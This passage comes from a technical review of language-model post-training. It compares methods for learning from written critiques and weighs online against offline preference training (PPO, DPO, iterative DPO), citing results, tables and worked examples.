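| MATH500, trained on the DAPO problems | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench stories | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

The gains were very large on two of the puzzles but only two to four points on MATH500. Multi-turn training achieved almost the full improvement only on Binary Matrix.

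Another test replaced each critique with a sentence indicating only whether the previous answer was correct. With self-distillation, these sentences worked clearly worse than full critiques on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500, so the content of the critiques mattered. However, the critic was about 30 times the size of the learner. Its critiques may have included parts of the solution, in which case some of the gain comes from having a stronger teacher.

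Song and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only on correct revisions, which is close to ILF with a reliable judge. This did worse than self-distillation, probably because the model learns nothing from failed revisions.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces GOLF, which puts all the failed attempts at a prompt, with their critiques, into one request for a revision. If one summary mentions the first date and another mentions the bicycle, the revision can include both. When a group's average reward is very low, GOLF replaces one failed attempt with a successful revision, which gives GRPO a difference in rewards to learn from.

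On open-ended tasks, GOLF raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 54.0 to 69.3, compared with 67.0 for GRPO with the same judge but no critiques. GOLF reportedly needed about 2.2 times fewer training steps to match the GRPO baseline, but each step also samples a second group of answers, the revisions, so the saving in generated text is probably much smaller. The reported advantage is larger for Llama-3.1-8B, but it relies heavily on one table entry of 69.67. That entry is 61% above the baseline, whereas the text gives a gain of 12.7% on that benchmark.

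### Teaching a reward model with an expert's critiques

Some tasks have no automatic check, and only a few experts can judge the answers. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tests how well a limited number of expert critiques can guide training on such tasks. A proxy reward model scores every answer during reinforcement learning. Training pauses when the policy starts to over-optimise the proxy, or after a fixed number of steps. The expert then critiques a sample of the policy's latest answers, the developer uses those critiques to update the proxy, and training resumes.

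The "expert" in these experiments was a stronger language model, not a person. In one set-up, Qwen3-8B learned to write 1,000-word stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan alignment research experiments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Each assessment contained a detailed critique and a score out of 100. In both set-ups, the proxy was a copy of the model being trained, to imitate a situation where the expert knows much more than the automated grader.

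Ye and Benton trained each policy directly on the expert's scores to find the best achievable result, using on the order of 100,000 assessments. This raised the average score the expert gave by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They measured what share of that gain each method with fewer assessments recovered. A method that recovered 80% on stories therefore improved the score by about 31 points.

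| Proxy reward model | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert feedback, only the expert's grading prompt | 8% | 39% |
| Prompted with a rubric | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer expert samples | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on fewer critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on more critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100% |

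The expert model wrote each rubric, or written marking scheme, after studying ten graded answers. Rubrics helped with stories, but only in the first round. Later rubrics couldn't correct the proxy's judgment of a policy that had already learned to exploit it. For Haiku 4.5, rubrics did no better than the expert's original grading prompt. Writing the rubrics used few of the expert's assessments, but choosing between them used 800 or more, and each check for over-optimisation used another 100.

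Fine-tuning worked much better. The proxy learned to reproduce the expert's whole assessment, with the reasoning first and the score at the end. The smallest version for stories started with 3,000 assessments and added 1,500 after every 500 training steps. The initial batch had to be large because fine-tuning on only a few assessments made the proxy agree with the expert less than it had without fine-tuning.

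The rounds of fresh feedback also mattered. Ye and Benton used proxies from successive rounds to train new Qwen3-8B policies from scratch, one policy per proxy. The second- and third-round proxies recovered the full gain, but the first-round proxy, which was based only on feedback on the original model's stories, did not. All the proxies agreed with the expert about equally well on early stories and differed only once the policy had changed. A fixed set of critiques, however detailed, therefore has the same weakness as a fixed set of rankings.

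A proxy can also agree with the expert on the whole and still be a bad guide. If small updates change each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage under the proxy, the expected change in the expert's score is roughly

$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\;\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{proxy}}\big]$$

where η is the size of the update. Suppose the expert gives four stories 70, 60, 50 and 40, and the proxy gives them advantages of 2, −1, 0 and −1. The average product is 10, so the formula predicts progress, even though the proxy puts the second-best story in joint last place. In practice, the prediction was too optimistic. It was nearly always positive, even in stretches of training where the expert's score fell. One likely reason is that problems such as incoherence or excessive length can reduce a story's quality very suddenly.

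Ye and Benton ran one or two seeds per method. The expert model used to train the proxy also scored the final answers, so "100%" means that the policy scored as high with that model as a policy trained directly on its scores. No human readers compared the stories.

### Training judges on human critiques

Two other papers from 2026 use human-written critiques to train generative reward models, which compare two answers in writing before choosing one. Developers usually reward such a model for choosing the answer that people preferred. But with only two options, the model can often be right for the wrong reason, for example by choosing summary B of the beach post for its "Thanks!"

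*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that models often choose the right answer but write a flawed critique. When Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right answer, its critique was flawed 26% of the time, compared with 44% for a 7-billion-parameter reward model. On mathematics problems, correct answers rarely came with invalid reasoning, because the right number is hard to guess.

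The method gives the judge a reward of 0 for a wrong choice and 1 for a right one, and adds a bonus of λ if a language model finds that the critique also makes the same main points as the human critique. On 49 hand-labelled examples, GPT-5 mini judged 86% of critiques correctly when it could compare them with a human one, but only 49% when it assessed them alone. The sample is very small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

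Most preference data include no human critiques, so a second model learns to predict the bonus for examples without them. This model needs regular updates because the judge's critiques change during training. Giving the bonus only to examples with human critiques worked worse than not using critiques at all.

In the main ablation, the 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% over seven benchmarks with the bonus and 61.6% without it. The paper prints 64.8% for the first figure, but the seven scores it reports average 63.4%. The effect on a policy seemed larger. Wang and colleagues compared two policies after 100 steps of GRPO, one trained with this judge and the other with a judge that had learned only from labels. Averaged over four evaluating models, the first policy won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%.

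Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, repeated the method with different models and 60,000 preference pairs, 12,000 of which had human critiques. They found almost no benefit. With Qwen3-4B, the bonus raised average accuracy from 65.9% to 66.3%, and with Gemma3-12B it lowered it from 67.4% to 67.2%. They were promoting their own method, so this is not a neutral replication, but it suggests that the gain is fragile.

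Their method, EnGRICH, keeps more of what the critique says. It trains a model to write a checklist of the points that a good critique of the two answers should make. A second model marks each point as matched, missing or incorrect, and the judge's bonus is proportional to

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

where m, u and e count the matched, missing and incorrect points. A critique with two matches, one omission and one error scores 0.57. If all the judge's attempts choose the wrong answer, the program shows it which points it missed or got wrong, without revealing the right choice, and lets it try again.

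EnGRICH reached 69.2% with Qwen3-4B and 70.3% with Gemma3-12B, and its results improved as the number of human critiques rose from zero to 12,000. A larger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned the critiques into checklists for the initial training, so some of the benefit may come from that model. Supervised fine-tuning to imitate the critiques directly was unreliable, raising Gemma3-12B's average by about two points but lowering Qwen3-4B's by one and a half.

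### Do words carry more information than rankings?

A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit, and a ranking of four answers at most 4.6 bits. A ten-word critique can identify one of thousands of possible faults, so in principle it can convey far more. Whether the model learns more depends on how much of that information is kept when the critique is converted into a training signal.

In ILF, the human critique affects the model only through one revised answer, so any part that the revision ignores is lost. The method of Wang and colleagues retains even less, because each correctly formatted critique from the judge receives one of three possible rewards, which carries at most 1.6 bits. The human critique is still more useful than a label here, because it can distinguish between the judge's critiques that all lead to the right choice. EnGRICH keeps the human critique's separate points,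 which may be why it gained more from the same human data.

The best evidence for the information argument comes from Ye and Benton, who trained one proxy only on the expert's scores, using as many assessments as the largest fine-tuning run for stories. Each update brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert, but in every round the policy over-optimised it within 200 steps. The proxy that learned from full assessments was much more robust. Proxies trained on the critiques recovered about 80% of the gain with or without the scores.

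However, the proxies differed in how they scored as well as in the amount of information. The score-only proxy produced its number directly from an extra output layer, whereas the other wrote out its reasoning before scoring, so some of the extra robustness may come from the reasoning itself. Ye and Benton ran the test only with Qwen3-8B.

The figure of "up to 20 times fewer" samples compares the paper's method with asking the expert to score every answer during training. It does not compare written feedback with rankings. Ordinary RLHF also avoids having the expert score every answer, because it trains a reward model on a limited number of labels.

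The other results support the same conclusion less strongly. Llama-3.1-8B learned more from full critiques than from being told only whether it was right, but a much larger model wrote the critiques. In the ILF experiment, critiques and comparisons together worked better than either alone, which suggests that they provide different information. A critique shows how to improve an answer, while comparisons help a reward model select the best of 64 finished answers.

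None of these experiments gave labellers equal time for each kind of feedback. In the minute it takes to write a useful critique of one summary, a labeller might rank several sets of summaries. Critiques probably contain more information per answer, but the evidence doesn't show that they contain more per hour of labelling.

### Wrong critiques and obedient models

Suppose the labeller misreads the beach post and writes, "It should say that he has known her for years." The ILF judge scores revisions only on whether they incorporate the feedback, so the revision that states this falsehood most clearly gets the highest score, and fine-tuning then trains the model to write it. A wrong critique can therefore introduce a new mistake, whereas a wrong ranking of two summaries can only favour a mistake that one of them already contains.

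Self-distillation offers better protection against bad critiques, because the reward depends on whether the second attempt solves the original problem. If a bad critique leads the policy to a wrong answer, that answer gets a negative advantage. On open-ended tasks, this protection depends on how well the reward model detects the error. Feedback modelling lacks this protection and trains the policy to predict every critique, right or wrong.

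Models that always accept criticism create a further problem, which *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines using school mathematics questions. The researchers trained one model to follow critiques faithfully when revising its answers, then trained a second, Qwen2.5-3B, to write the critiques. They first tried the obvious reward for the critic, which is whether the revised answer is correct, but this made the critic too cautious. It learned to leave correct answers alone but didn't get much better at getting wrong ones fixed.

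Another reward gave the critic 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and 0.2 for leaving a right answer right. This made the critic too aggressive, and it often led the other model to abandon correct answers, because the reward favored objecting even to answers that were probably right. If an objection always corrects a wrong answer and always makes a right one wrong, then objecting to an answer that is right with probability p earns 1 − p on average, while approving it earns 0.2p. The critic therefore does better by objecting whenever p is below 83%.

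Xi and colleagues trace both failures to the critic's poor judgment of whether an answer is correct. They therefore trained it in two stages, first to recognise correct answers and then to give useful advice, and kept rewarding accurate judgment in the second stage. With Qwen2.5-7B, they report gains of 9% on the tasks used in training and 5.7% on others. The first stage requires an answer key, which developers don't have for summaries or stories.

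### The cost of written feedback

The ILF dataset and the later human evaluations cost $40,000 in total, or $8 for each of the 5,000 training posts. The dataset included a comparison, a critique and an ideal summary for each post. The summaries were only a sentence or two long.

Critiques of longer answers would cost much more. Ye and Benton's figures for stories imply about 150,000 expert assessments for direct training, so "20 times fewer" still means about 7,500 critiques of 1,000-word stories. At $8 each, these would cost $60,000, and a careful expert would need far longer for a story than an annotator needs for a short summary. Ye and Benton also tried to reduce the number of critiques by choosing the most informative answers for the expert, but picking those on which the proxy's grades varied most, or on which the proxy disagreed most with the expert, was no better than picking at random.

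Public datasets of written feedback are also scarce. Wang and colleagues note that most preference datasets contain only labels, and they took their human critiques from HelpSteer3, the same collection Li and colleagues used. Because of this scarcity, both papers put a lot of effort into extending a small number of critiques to data without any.

Most of the recent experiments that train a policy on critiques use a language model as the critic. Its feedback is cheap, fluent and fairly uniform. Human feedback is more varied, which can make a method fail. The first ILF paper used a text-embedding model to select the revision closest in meaning to the critique. This worked when the researchers wrote the critiques themselves. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, where many annotators wrote them, the same rule did no better than choosing at random.

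## Online and offline methods compared on quality and reliability

A developer with a set of labelled pairs can train a policy on them directly (offline), or fit a reward model to them and use it to train the policy on its own new answers (online). The main head-to-head tests favour online training, but they control for different factors, and they measure the quality of the best models more than how reliably each method produces them.

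### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In a fair comparison of online and offline methods, both runs should start from the same model and learn from the same labels. They should get similar tuning effort, because a well-tuned version of one method often beats a poorly tuned version of another. The comparison should also account for compute, since PPO can use dozens of times as much as DPO. Because answers get worse once a policy moves too far from the reference model, comparing only one checkpoint from each run can be misleading.

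In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang and colleagues used the same loss for online and offline training and changed only where the answers came from. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, submitted to ICLR 2026, reports a similar experiment with a different loss. Xu and colleagues instead compared complete methods, testing PPO against DPO and related methods.

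| Factor | Tang and colleagues | *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* | Xu and colleagues, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Same | Same | Same |
| Starting model | Same | Same | Same |
| Loss | Same (IPO) | Same (DPO) | Different |
| Tuning | More for offline | Same settings for both | Detailed study of PPO's settings |
| Compute | Not matched | Same number of updates, extra sampling online | Not matched |
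| Distance from reference model | Compared at equal KL divergence | Not matched | Not matched |

The first two studies don't use PPO. Their online runs have no critic or clipping, so they test the value of using fresh answers generated during training but don't show how hard PPO is to run.

### One loss, two sources of answers

Tang and colleagues took pairs of answers from four public datasets, covering summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and side-by-side chatbot comparisons. They relabelled every pair with an 11-billion-parameter preference model in place of human raters, then trained a 770-million-parameter policy offline on these pairs. For the online run, they trained a proxy preference model of the same size on the same pairs and used it to label new answers from an identical policy. To evaluate both policies, they used the large preference model to compare each policy's answers with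 those of a fixed baseline on 2,048 prompts.

With both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the supervised model. At equal KL divergence, the online policies generally did better, and their best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was largest for summaries and helpfulness.

An online advantage is expected in a game, where every new attempt receives a true score. Here the only labels for the new answers came from a model trained on the old ones, so both policies ultimately depended on the same judgements.

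### Five possible explanations

The team tested five explanations, one of which was that an online run covers a wider range of answers. They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order would have reproduced the online run, apart from hardware noise. In random order, the pairs were little better than the original dataset, except on the chatbot comparisons, where the policy came close to the online one. Light shuffling did no harm, so the answers don't have to come from exactly the current policy, but the policy does have to train on them at roughly the stage when it might have written them.

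Another explanation was that the stored answers were too poor. To test this, the team had the final online policy write both answers in every pair and the large model label them. Training on these pairs produced a policy only slightly better than the supervised model and much worse than the one that had written the answers. In theory, the best offline solution should improve on the policy that produced the data. The team suspects the theory fails here because it assumes this policy gives every possible answer some probability, which isn't true in practice.

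The loss might also have caused the gap, since IPO lowers the probability of rejected answers as well as raising that of preferred ones. To test this, the team instead trained the policy only to imitate the better answer in each pair. The gap remained, except on the chatbot comparisons, where offline training did as well or slightly better. With this simpler loss, training on shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so a wider range of answers may explain more of the gap when the policy only imitates.

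Increasing the policy's size to 3 and then 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly. But the larger policies made much better use of the shuffled online data on two of the three tasks, which suggests that the order of the answers matters less as models get larger.

The last explanation was that offline policies might write worse answers because they are poor at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, the task they are trained on. The proxy preference model was a better classifier than an offline policy of the same size, but among the offline policies, better classifiers didn't tend to have higher win rates. The offline policies also ranked 60 to 70% of the stored pairs correctly, while the online policies ranked less than 50% correctly and wrote better answers.

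An online policy never fully learns a fixed set of pairs, because the answers change as soon as it learns to separate the current batch. But each online update acts on answers that the policy is likely to write, so it changes what the policy writes next more directly than an offline update does. Likelihood displacement occurred in every run, and the stored preferred answers lost the most probability in the offline runs.

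The team also varied how far the answers in each pair were from the starting policy. Pairs worked much better if at least one of the two answers came from the supervised model. A large difference in quality within each pair didn't help if both answers came from later policies. Developers training offline should therefore collect answers from the model they are about to train, even if a stronger model could write better ones.

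### PPO, DPO, RRHF and PRO on dialogue

Xu and colleagues ran every method on the dialogue task from their PPO ablation, which uses Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They measured the reward score and had GPT-4 compare each method's answers with the dataset's preferred answers and with the supervised model's answers. The table gives wins and losses per 100 comparisons, and the rest were ties.

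| Method | Reward | Wins and losses against preferred answers | Wins and losses against supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 0.523 | 28 to 39 | 29 to 34 |
| PRO | 0.529 | 37 to 37 | 34 to 33 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 55 to 24 | 53 to 16 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 55 to 27 | 54 to 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 57 to 22 | 58 to 13 |

The supervised model had a reward of 0.532, so RRHF and PRO did not improve on it by this measure. In the paper that introduced PRO, it beat DPO on the same kind of dialogue data. This reversal is a good reason to give more weight to comparisons by outsiders, although Xu and colleagues had their own interest in showing that PPO could do well.

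PPO's lead over DPO is much clearer in the reward than in GPT-4's judgements. When GPT-4 compared the two, it preferred PPO 42 times and DPO 30 times, with 28 ties. If these figures come from 100 comparisons, chance alone would produce a margin at least that large about one time in five. Against iterative DPO, PPO won 36 to 28, with 36 ties. These results suggest that online training has a modest advantage on dialogue, and that iterative DPO achieves most of it.

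*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) cites *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison and colleagues, 2024) as a second comparison that found RLHF performed better than DPO.

### PPO and DPO on programming problems

The largest differences were on code problems. Xu and colleagues again gave the model five attempts at each APPS problem. On the harder CodeContests set, the model wrote 1,000 programs for each problem, tried them on the public tests and submitted ten to the hidden tests.

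| Training | APPS introductory, 7B | APPS introductory, 13B | APPS introductory, 34B | CodeContests, 34B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 30.0% | 33.7% | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | – | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 33.0% | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 29.4% | 36.4% | 44.4% | 22.4% |

The 22.4% score was higher than the 16.4% reached by AlphaCode, DeepMind's 41-billion-parameter system. At 7 billion parameters, however, PPO did slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning alone at all three levels of difficulty in APPS. The paper's claim that PPO beats other methods in every case therefore doesn't hold if those methods include supervised fine-tuning.

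These results provide little evidence about learning from preferences, because PPO's reward came from real test cases. PPO got an accurate correctness label for every new program it generated, whereas DPO on CodeContests trained only on the correct and incorrect programs already in the dataset. PPO would not have this advantage with a learned reward model.

Iterative DPO is the fairer comparison because it used test cases to label the model's own programs. On APPS, the model wrote five programs per problem, and if all of them failed, the team used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred answer. Many pairs therefore contrasted a dataset solution with one of the model's own programs. The CHES results and the experiments of Tang and colleagues both suggest that the choice of pairs can determine whether offline training works, so different pairs might have helped here.

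DPO's fall from 15.2% to zero looks more like a failed run than the limit of the method. After one pass over the data, the model was writing meaningless fragments of code. Online runs can also damage a model on these problems, as the PPO ablation showed.

### Judging may be easier than writing

In principle, a reward model shouldn't help, because all its information about people's preferences comes from the labelled pairs, and sampling new answers adds none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if reward models and policies can represent the same set of rewards, that set includes the ideal solutions, and training finds the true optimum.

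The paper's experiments nevertheless show a clear gap. The team trained Pythia models on the Reddit summaries with DPO. For the online version, the model wrote 25 summaries of each post, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair. Both versions used the same settings and number of updates. Since the model wrote all the summaries before the updates began, the online version was really one round of iterative DPO.

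GPT-4o compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. The 1.4-billion-parameter model won 49.7% of comparisons after one pass of offline DPO, 52.2% after two passes and 56.1% after online DPO. Applying online DPO to the model that had already had one pass of offline DPO raised its win rate by almost ten points, to 59.3%, using a reward model trained on the same pairs and no new human labels. At 2.8 billion parameters, offline DPO reached 54.9% and online DPO 60.8%.

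The paper's explanation is that judging is easier to learn than writing. A reader can notice that a summary leaves out the first date without being able to write a good summary. If the rule for judging is simple, a reward model can learn it from fairly few pairs. Reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that score well under that rule. DPO must choose among all policies that fit the pairs, including many that fit them for complicated and mistaken reasons, so it needs more data to find a good one.

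Some evidence supports the claim that judging summaries is simple. When the team used reward models to pick the best of up to 25 summaries, a reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one the same size, and a much larger one did no better. Using a larger policy did improve the results.

The explanation also predicts that online training will have no advantage where judging is as hard as writing. The team tested this on two tasks, each time applying online DPO to a 1.4-billion-parameter model already trained with offline DPO. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which required little planning. The win rate rose only from 21.9% to 23.2%. In the second, the score measured how many words a summary shared, in the same order, with a human-written one that the model couldn't see. Judging well would require knowing the hidden summary, and anyone who knew it could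 copy it. The score went from 0.354 to 0.352 with online DPO, and to 0.358 with a second pass of offline DPO.

Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible causes. A reward model that must predict the wording of a hidden summary may be inaccurate, in which case there would be no reason to expect online training to help. The shuffled data of Tang and colleagues are also hard to reconcile with this account. A proxy model had labelled all those answers, so the offline policy already benefited from an easily trained judge, yet it usually performed much worse than the online policy. This suggests a separate benefit from learning on answers close to the policy's current outputs.

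### When a model can't represent the right answer

The proof that RLHF and DPO are equivalent assumes that the reward model and the policy are both flexible enough for their tasks. Shi and colleagues compare the methods when one or both are too limited, given unlimited preference data. If only the policy is too limited, RLHF does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the reward model is too limited, the order reverses, because RLHF optimises the wrong reward while DPO doesn't use a separate reward model. If both are too limited, either method can do better, but they tie when the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards, and online DPO can then outperform both methods.

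A made-up example shows how a limited policy can hurt DPO. Suppose a prompt has three answers with true rewards of 3 for A, 0 for B and −6 for C. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and β is 1. The policy is too simple to give A and C different probabilities. Since C does twice as much harm as A does good, the best choice is to make both less likely. RLHF with an accurate reward model reduces each to 15%.

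DPO learns only from how often each answer wins. A beats B 95% of the time, and B beats C 99.8% of the time. Because these win rates are close, their effects on the policy almost cancel, and DPO gives A and C a probability of 32% each. Its average reward is −0.97, compared with −0.46 for RLHF. A reward model could recover the true reward differences from the win rates, but this policy can't represent them.

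With limited data, DPO can fall behind even if the policy is flexible enough. Shi and colleagues consider a two-token answer whose reward depends on the first token through only k of d features. A reward model can exploit the fact that most features are irrelevant. A policy's probability for the first token also has to account for how the answer is likely to continue, and this can bring the irrelevant features back in. Ignoring constants and minor terms, the bounds on the estimation error are

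$$\text{reward model} \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{k \log d}{n}}, \qquad \text{DPO policy} \gtrsim \frac{d}{n}$$

where n is the number of labelled pairs. With 10,000 features of which 10 matter, the reward model needs on the order of 100 pairs to get the error down to a fixed level, while the policy needs on the order of 10,000. The policy's bound falls faster as data accumulate, so these formulas guarantee the reward model an advantage only up to about a million pairs. A slower method that searches for the best small set of features would keep its advantage beyond that.

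The paper's experiments used a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, with three seeds. Reward models ranked answers better than DPO policies did when pairs were scarce. This agrees with the theory, but the experiments were very small.

Developers have often used reward models much smaller than their policies, including a 6-billion-parameter one for the largest InstructGPT model. By this theory, a reward model that is too small could cancel RLHF's advantage. The best-of-25 results in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* suggest that this isn't a problem for short summaries. The reward model's size could matter more where judging an answer takes specialist knowledge.

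### Research agents trained offline

Offline training is especially attractive when every attempt costs money. A research agent answers a question by searching the web and reading pages over many steps, so training it online means paying for searches throughout the run. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that 50 steps of GRPO with an 8-billion-parameter agent cost about $350 in search fees, and that each step took 20 to 30 minutes. The training also faced a reliability risk unrelated to the algorithm, because bursts of requests could hit rate limits or cause outside services to fail.

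The team therefore trained their agent, OffSeeker, entirely offline. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 33,000 complete research attempts by stronger models. The resulting model then made several attempts at each task, a language model scored them, and the two best and two worst formed four pairs. The team then used DPO to train the model on about 21,000 of these pairs. Because the pairs came from the model being trained, this method follows the advice drawn from Tang and colleagues' experiments.

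Zhou and colleagues put OffSeeker's search cost during training at zero, but collecting the training data required searches. At their price of $1 per 1,000 searches, 33,000 attempts with about 11 tool calls each would cost about $370 if every call were a search. This estimate excludes the attempts they discarded and those they made for DPO. The saving is clearer for other developers, who can reuse the published data for free.

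OffSeeker scored higher than WebExplorer-8B, a similar-sized agent trained online, on three of six benchmarks and lower on the other three. The two systems learned from different data, so this shows that an offline agent can compete, but not which kind of training is better. Comparing each system before and after its final stage of training is more informative:

| System and final stage | GAIA | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp | Humanity's Last Exam |
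|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffSeeker-8B, DPO | 47.6 to 51.5 | 24.2 to 26.6 | 10.6 to 12.8 | 11.7 to 13.8 |
| DeepDive-9B, online | – | 15.7 to 15.1 | 5.6 to 6.3 | – |
| WebSailor-v2-30B, online | 66.0 to 74.1 | 28.3 to 44.1 | 24.4 to 35.3 | 23.9 to 30.6 |

Most of OffSeeker's ability came from imitation, and DPO added two to four points on these tests. Online training did almost nothing for DeepDive but added seven to sixteen points to WebSailor. WebSailor is a larger model with its own data, which may explain part of the difference. Its gains still suggest that a developer who stops after offline training may miss a substantial improvement.

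A model's score after offline training can also poorly predict how well it will perform after later online training. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied different kinds of supervised fine-tuning to models, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on logic puzzles. With a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the fine-tuning loss that scored best before reinforcement learning produced the worst model after it. The team attributes this to training data that the model itself would rarely write. They tested imitation of worked solutions, not preference training, so DPO may behave differently.

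### Tuning, compute and failed runs

Tuning effort doesn't explain why offline training did worse than online training in Tang and colleagues' experiments. They used the same online settings on all four datasets, though those settings drew on extensive earlier tuning for summarisation. For offline training, they varied the learning rate, the strength of regularisation and the length of the run, and included the results of every combination they tried. The results suggest that a simple online method can carry over to new tasks without much retuning, but they aren't evidence about PPO, which has a critic and more settings to tune.

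DPO has fewer settings to tune, but its results depend heavily on the data and the starting model. Xu and colleagues saw this on both code and safety data. On the safety data, further supervised fine-tuning before DPO changed the results considerably. A developer may therefore save time on tuning but spend it on preparing better preference pairs.

Offline training uses less compute than online training, but none of the three main comparisons spent the difference on the offline method. A developer could use it to train a larger policy offline, which might well beat a smaller one trained online. Tang and colleagues' scaling test doesn't show whether it would, because it compares each policy with the best online policy of the same size.

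Evidence on reliability is weaker still. Shi and colleagues describe DPO as more stable than RLHF because its loss is supervised, but they don't measure the difference. In their experiments, they replaced PPO with a simpler policy gradient to make training more stable, which at least suggests they expected PPO to be unstable.

Their experiments and those in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* used three seeds, while the tables of Xu and colleagues give no spread between runs. Three seeds can show that an average gap isn't due to a single lucky run, but they are too few to measure how often a method fails. A method that collapses in one run out of ten has a 73% chance of completing three runs without a failure, and one that fails half the time still has a one in eight chance. Finding out whether online or offline training fails more often would take dozens of runs of each, with every failed run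 included in the results.

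## Adding fresh model outputs to offline training

Iterative DPO trains on newly labelled answers from the policy in each round, so it falls between training on a fixed dataset and running a full online loop. How often the answers are refreshed and who labels them matter more than the choice of loss.

### One round of iterative DPO

*RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete recipe for training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. In each of three rounds, the current policy generated 16 answers to each of 20,000 prompts, half of them at a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. A reward model scored all 320,000 answers. The team paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt with the lowest-scoring one and ran DPO on these pairs together with those from earlier rounds. The updated policy generated the answers for the next round.

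Suppose the policy writes four summaries of the beach post, with rewards of 1.8, 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6. The program pairs the first and last and discards the other two. A wide gap in reward makes the label more likely to be right. But the reward model is also more likely to have overrated the top answer out of 16 than most of the others.

The team used a reward model that scores one answer at a time, although a model that compares two answers was better at reasoning. Ranking 16 answers takes 16 scores with the first model and 120 comparisons with the second, if it compares every pair.

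After each round the developer has to choose a starting point and a reference model. Dong and colleagues continued from the latest policy, which halved training time compared with restarting from the supervised model and did no harm that they could see. They kept the supervised model as the reference throughout. The alternative is to reset the reference to the latest policy each round. If the reward stays the same and each round reaches its exact solution, then after k rounds with resets

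$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{k\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Resetting the reference model to the latest policy after each round makes three rounds at β = 0.1 equivalent to one round at β = 0.033. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by 20 after three rounds, compared with 2.7 after one. Resetting therefore weakens the KL penalty a little more each round, much as a moving reference model does in PPO.

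AlpacaEval 2 uses a judge model to compare answers with a baseline's, correcting for length. On this benchmark, the supervised model won 10.2% of comparisons, offline DPO 22.5% and iterative DPO 31.3%. The reward model was trained on a broad mixture of public preference data, so some of the gain from offline to iterative DPO may come from that extra data rather than from the iterative rounds.

### Two variants

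In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the policy generates several answers, a scorer picks the best, and supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate it. In the beach example, the model would train only on the summary with a reward of 1.8. Like Chain of Hindsight, the method avoids the main cause of likelihood displacement, but it learns nothing from bad answers. Each round moves the policy only a limited distance, adding at most 1.8 nats of KL divergence if the policy perfectly imitates the best of 16 answers.

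Online DPO is iterative DPO with only one update per round. In each round, the current policy generates two or more new answers to each prompt in the batch, a scorer ranks them, and the program uses the rankings to make a DPO update.

### How often to refresh

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the number of updates between refreshes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics and chat. For mathematics, a program checked the final answers, and each pair combined a random correct answer with a random wrong one. For chat, the prompts came from real ChatGPT conversations, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model chose the best and worst answers. The table gives accuracy on two sets of maths problems and scores on two chat benchmarks graded by GPT-4 models.

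| When the sampling model changes | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% | 27.8 |
| Never (offline DPO) | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% | 38.2 |
| Every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% | 43.0 |
| Every 5 updates | – | – | 78.7% | 49.8 |
| Every update (online DPO) | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% | 50.4 |
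| Every update (GRPO) | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% | 54.3 |

In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing after every update. In chat, an interval of 100 was too unstable to use, perhaps because the run had only 1,000 prompts and would have gone through them about three times between refreshes. With an interval of ten, the chat model nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval but trailed it by seven points on Arena-Hard. The reported errors measure variation across repeated samples from finished models, not across repeated training runs, so small differences between rows mean little.

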